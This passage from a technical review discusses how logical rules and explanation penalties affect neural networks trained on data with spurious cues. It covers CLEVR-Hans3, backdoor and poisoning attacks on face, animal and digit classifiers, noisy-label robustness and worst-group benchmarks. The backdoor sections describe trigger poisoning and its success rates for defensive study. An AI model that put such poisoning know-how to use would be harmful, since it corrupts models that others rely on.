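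The neuro-symbolic model did better even without guidance, but it had an advantage because Stammer and colleagues had trained its first module on labelled scenes from the original CLEVR dataset, which doesn't have the planted cues. The second module still learned the cues, and accuracy fell by 17 points.

### Penalties on explanations

The guidance enters through the training loss, as a penalty on the evidence that the network used.

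The first step is to measure how much each entry in the table contributed to the prediction. For this, Stammer and colleagues used a method called integrated gradients. If $z_j$ is an entry's value and $g$ is the network's output for a class, its contribution is

$$\hat e_j = z_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g(\alpha z)}{\partial z_j}\, d\alpha$$

The formula increases all entries from zero to their actual values and adds up how strongly the output responds to entry $j$ along the way. For a linear score, the contribution of entry $j$ is its weight times its value. In the running example, with $r = +1$ and $s = -1$, the contributions to the log-odds are 2.197 and −2.944. Stammer and colleagues kept only the positive contributions.

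The next step is to turn the rule into a mask $A$, with $A_j = 1$ for entries that should matter and 0 for the rest. For class 1, the mask marks the size and shape of the large cube and the large cylinder, but not their colour. The penalty is the squared difference between the mask and the contributions, averaged over the $N$ training scenes:

$$\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_j \big(A_{ij} - \hat e_{ij}\big)^2$$

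This penalty raised the neuro-symbolic model's test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 from 81.71% to 91.31%. When the researchers replaced the first module's tables with correct ones, accuracy was nearly perfect, so many of the remaining errors came from misread objects.

However, the masks came from the full definition of every class, which is what the network was supposed to learn. The result shows that a penalty can transfer a known rule to a network despite misleading data, but not how much a partial rule would help.

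Stammer and colleagues tested a partial rule separately: grey should never affect the prediction, whatever the class. They took the penalty for this from *Right for the Right Reasons* by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), an earlier paper than the one of the same name by Andolfi and Giunchiglia. Here $A_j$ is 1 for the forbidden entries, and the penalty for one scene is

$$\lambda \sum_j \Big(A_j\, \frac{\partial}{\partial z_j} \sum_k \ln \hat y_k\Big)^2$$

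where $\hat y_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The derivative measures how much a small change in a forbidden entry would change the predicted log-probabilities. If the network ignores the entry, the penalty is zero.

In the running example, suppose the rule is "never use $s$". If $p$ is the probability of the positive label and $w_s$ the weight on $s$, the derivative is $(1-2p)\,w_s$, so the penalty is

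$$\lambda\,(1-2p)^2\, w_s^2$$

It acts directly on the cue's weight, except on inputs where the classifier is undecided. At $\lambda \approx 0.02$, the weight on $r$ overtakes the weight on $s$, and accuracy in use rises from 50% to 90%. At $\lambda = 1$, the log-odds are about $2.06\,r + 0.12\,s$, and the average loss in use is 0.327, compared with about 0.500 at best for the semantic-loss penalty.

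This works only if the network receives the cue as a separate input, which is rare with images. Stammer and colleagues mention that a network trained with an earlier penalty on explanations reached only 31% accuracy on digits with inverted colours.

On CLEVR-Hans3, the rule against grey raised test accuracy on class 1 from 52.98% to 83.50%. Accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.71% to 83.26%, and it varied by several points between the five runs. Since the classes are equally large, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%.

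Stammer and colleagues don't comment on this drop. Without grey as evidence, the network may have assigned more scenes from the other classes to class 1. It may also have relied more on the metal sphere, which the rule didn't mention. The rule correctly named one cue and raised accuracy on the class that cue affected, but accuracy elsewhere fell by almost as much.

### Planted triggers and the semantic loss

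In a *backdoor attack*, someone alters part of the training data so that the network gives a chosen label to any input with a certain mark, called the trigger. The trigger is an extreme spurious cue, because it has nothing to do with the right answer. The attack success rate is how often the network gives the chosen label to test inputs with the trigger.

In June 2025, several students at Delft University of Technology completed bachelor's theses on whether rules protect against such attacks. The studies are small, but the published papers on rules mostly don't measure this.

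In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Becerra Merodio (2025) trained networks to assign 40 labels to photographs of faces. One training image in ten had both a backdoor trigger and the label "moustache". A semantic-loss penalty added rules that related labels to one another and did not involve the trigger, such as "anyone with a moustache is male" and "nobody with a moustache has the label 'no beard'".

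Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracy on labels that are present and on labels that are absent.

| Rules | Penalty weight | Attack success | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.82% | about 77% |
| 48 rules, none about moustaches | 0.2 | 99.47% | about 77% |
| 4 rules, focused on moustaches | 0.2 | 99.89% | about 77% |
| All 50 rules | 0.1 | 99.86% | 77.56% |
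| All 50 rules | 0.2 | 68.13% | about 77% |
| All 50 rules | 2 | 9.40% | 63.15% |
| 4 rules, focused on moustaches | 2 | 41.91% | 73.09% |

Rules that didn't involve the attacked label gave no protection. The four rules about moustaches also failed at a weight of 0.2, but at a weight of 2 they lowered the attack's success rate. They may have failed at the lower weight because the software doesn't adjust the loss for the number of rules, so a short list has less influence.

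A network that relies entirely on a spurious cue can normally still satisfy a rule that mentions only labels, as the shark and seal example showed. Such a rule could help here because the attack changed one label and left the others alone. A woman's face with the trigger was labelled "moustache" but not "male", which breaks the rule that "moustache" implies "male". Making the antecedent false is usually an unwanted way to satisfy a rule, but here it was correct because it meant not predicting the false "moustache" label.

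A simple calculation shows how strong the penalty has to be. If the network is certain that the face is not male, and $a$ is its probability for "moustache", the loss on this label and one rule is

$$-\ln a - w \ln(1-a)$$

This is lowest at $a = 1/(1+w)$, so the rule prevails once its weight exceeds that of the false label. The running example has the same threshold when the cue matches the label in every training example. (The weights in the thesis are on a different scale, because it also multiplies the ordinary loss by a constant.)

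The strongest penalty seems to have made the network predict too few moustaches. More than 80% of the faces are labelled "no beard", so the rules allow a moustache on somewhat under 20% of them. The attack success rate of 9.40% is lower than that, which suggests that the network also stopped predicting moustaches on many faces where the rules allow them. The fall in balanced accuracy to 63.15%, when guessing would give 50%, fits this explanation.

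Becerra Merodio used one random seed, and the attack's success rates were still fluctuating when training ended. With all 50 rules at a weight of 0.2, they ranged from 68.13% to 78.23% across triggers, still well below the plain network's 98.82%. A more serious limitation, which the thesis points out, is that Becerra Merodio controlled both the target of the attack and the rules, whereas a real developer would not know which label needs protection.

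### Where the rules come from

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Networks Against Backdoor Threats* (Hamar, 2025) also used the semantic loss, but compared different ways of obtaining the rules. The network had to recognise 45 attributes in photographs of 20 kinds of animal. The false labels described an animal that has hooves and flippers and can fly, so they contradicted many plausible rules.

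One set of rules came from pairs of attributes that were strongly correlated across the animals. A search for implications, such as "an animal with flippers can swim", produced another set of about 500 rules. For the last set, Hamar restricted the implications that involved rare attributes and checked the rules by hand, which left about 300.

Only the hand-checked set clearly reduced the attack's success. Accuracy on clean images approached 90% with every set. The automatic search could produce contradictory implications when a big animal and a small one shared an attribute. Hamar gives the example of "animals that eat insects are big" and "animals that eat insects are small".

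This directly supports the earlier concern that a statistical search can turn spurious correlations in the data into rules. Even with the hand-checked rules, attacks succeeded more often when they altered more of the training images.

### Triggers in logic tensor networks

*Towards Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Data Poisoning Backdoor Attacks* (Guranda, 2025) tested a logic tensor network on digit addition, with the rule of addition in the training loss. Each poisoned example was labelled with the sum that would be correct if the digit with the trigger were a 1.

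In the five set-ups where one of the two images had the trigger, the attack succeeded in 12% to 100% of cases, though the thesis gives three different rates for one of them (93%, about 100% and 89%). Accuracy on clean sums stayed at 90% or more. When both images had the trigger, the reported success rate was zero.

That zero is misleading, because an attack counted as successful only if the network read each image with the trigger as a 1. In one of these set-ups, the network gave the attacker's sum, 2, in 45% of cases without reading both digits as 1s. The attack therefore often changed the answer through a reasoning shortcut.

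Performance was less robust on sums of two-digit numbers. In five of nine set-ups, accuracy on clean sums fell to 20% or less. In three others, the network stayed accurate but the attack succeeded in 97% of cases. Only one set-up, which used longer training, combined a low attack success rate (3%) with an accuracy of 85%.

Guranda also attacked a plain network and measured an attack success rate of 99.93%. But that network learned to recognise single digits from individual labels, so the figure is not a fair baseline for the logic tensor network.

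A sum that treats the altered digit as a 1 still satisfies the rule of addition, so the rule did not block this attack and instead helped the network learn the false reading. In the face experiment, however, the false labels contradicted the rules. A rule about labels or concepts seems to protect against a planted cue only when the cue leads to predictions that break the rule.

*How Robust Is Neural-Symbolic Model Logic Tensor Networks* (Chiru, 2025) tested attacks on the training data. Attacks that left the labels correct succeeded in at most about 15% of cases when the network had to find the remainder after dividing one digit by another. The rate rose to about 75% when the attacks altered the labels. On addition, attacks with correct labels rarely achieved their goal but still lowered accuracy by roughly 35%.

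In another thesis, *The Effect of Adverserial Attacks on Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2025), Langeveld found that poisoning generally raised a theoretical upper limit on the risk of reasoning shortcuts in DeepProbLog.

### Missing, noisy and mislabelled data

Data can also be flawed without favouring any particular cue. In *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of Knowledge Injection Techniques*, Rafanelli, Magnini and colleagues (2024) randomly damaged three datasets by removing up to 95% of the training examples, adding noise to the inputs, or giving up to 90% of the examples a wrong label.

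The datasets cover breast cancer examinations, DNA sequences and census records on income. Each rule maps the input to a label. Biologists had written the rules for DNA, and the researchers wrote the others.

Of the three methods, only KILL uses a penalty term. KINS extends an ordinary network with trainable modules that imitate the rules, and KBANN, a system from around 1990, builds the whole network from the rules. Both change the network's structure, so neither fits neatly into the categories of input features, output adjustments and penalty terms.

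To measure robustness, Rafanelli and colleagues divided a network's accuracy after the damage by its accuracy before, multiplied this ratio by the amount of damage, and averaged the products over all levels of damage. The table shows this average relative to that of a plain network. Values above 1 mean the rules made the network more robust. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference in accuracy from the plain network.

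| Damage | Dataset | KINS | KILL | KBANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing examples | Cancer | 1.05* | 1.03 | 1.04* |
| | DNA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84* |
| | Income | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00* |
| Noisy inputs | Cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| | DNA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| | Income | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong labels | Cancer | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| | DNA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.67* |
| | Income | 0.99 | 1.17 | 0.98 |

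No method was the most robust in every case. Rules helped most consistently when training examples were missing, although KBANN did much worse than the plain network on DNA once more than half of the examples were gone. None of the methods made a significant difference against noise.

Rafanelli and colleagues' significance test found no significant difference between KILL's accuracy and the plain network's in any of the nine comparisons, including the one with a score of 1.17. The test therefore doesn't support their conclusion that KILL tolerates wrong labels best, which they based on its scores above 1 on all three datasets.

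The clearest success was KBANN's accuracy on mislabelled DNA data. With 90% of the labels wrong, it was still nearly 70% accurate, while the other networks fell to about 20%. Rafanelli and colleagues attribute this to how closely KBANN follows the rules, which limits the influence of the labels. Following the rules closely may also explain its poor result with missing data, because the DNA rules work well for only one of the three classes.

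These experiments provide little evidence about spurious correlations, because random corruption affects all signals alike. If a fifth of the labels in the running example were flipped at random, $r$ would agree with the label in 74% of training examples instead of 90%, and $s$ in 77% instead of 95%. The cue $s$ would still be the better predictor, and the classifier would still rely on it.

### Earlier tests on language

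The "A but B" rule for sentiment addresses a plausible source of error, since the words before "but" can point to the wrong sentiment. It helped mainly when used to adjust the classifier's outputs at prediction time. However, Hu and colleagues (2016) and Krishna and colleagues (2018) tested it on sentences from the same collection as the training data, without planting a spurious cue.

Minervini and Riedel (2018) trained models of *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One of their rules was that if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. They searched for sentence pairs on which the model broke the rules and added a penalty on these pairs to the training loss. This improved accuracy on pairs chosen to expose violations, but not always on ordinary test sets.

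These rules relate the model's answers on different inputs and don't specify any misleading cue. A model that uses a cue the same way in both directions would satisfy the rule about contradiction.

### Worst-group accuracy

Research on spurious correlations uses different standard tests from most papers on rules. A widely used one is Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs in which the background is the spurious cue. According to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), its training images are 73% landbirds on land, 22% waterbirds on water, 4% landbirds on water and 1% waterbirds on land. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) notes that the last group contains only 56 images.

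On such data, a classifier can have high average accuracy and still get every example in the small groups wrong. Researchers therefore compute the accuracy separately for each combination of label and cue and report the lowest, called the *worst-group accuracy*. In the running example, the ordinary classifier averages 95% accuracy on the training data, but its worst-group accuracy is 0% because it is wrong whenever the cue is wrong. A classifier that follows $r$ is 90% accurate in every group.

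*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists results for methods that use no logical rules. Group DRO concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, so it needs a group label for each training image. JTT trains a network, gives more weight to the examples the network misclassified, and trains again. It needs group labels only for validation.

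| Worst-group accuracy | Group DRO | JTT |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.4% | 86.7% |
| CelebA (faces) | 88.9% | 81.1% |
| MultiNLI (language inference) | 77.7% | 72.6% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 70.0% | 69.3% |

A limited search found no 2025 or 2026 experiment that adds logical rules on one of these benchmarks and reports worst-group accuracy, though one may exist. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), for example, tests on six such datasets and compares its method with Group DRO and other approaches that reweight, mix or regularise the data or the network's representations. A suitable rule for Waterbirds might be "a bird with webbed feet is a waterbird", but a classifier using it would have to beat methods that already exceed 90% accuracy in the worst group.

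Rules could be more useful where the training data contain no counterexamples to the spurious correlation, because reweighting then has no such examples to emphasize. In Waterbirds-100, for example, every waterbird appears on water and every landbird on land. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) reaches a worst-group accuracy of 86.3% on this dataset, compared with 56.7% for the best competing method. It uses a small number of *invariance pairs*, which are pairs of inputs that should receive the same prediction although the misleading feature differs. The pairs express the rule "ignore the background" through examples rather than logic.
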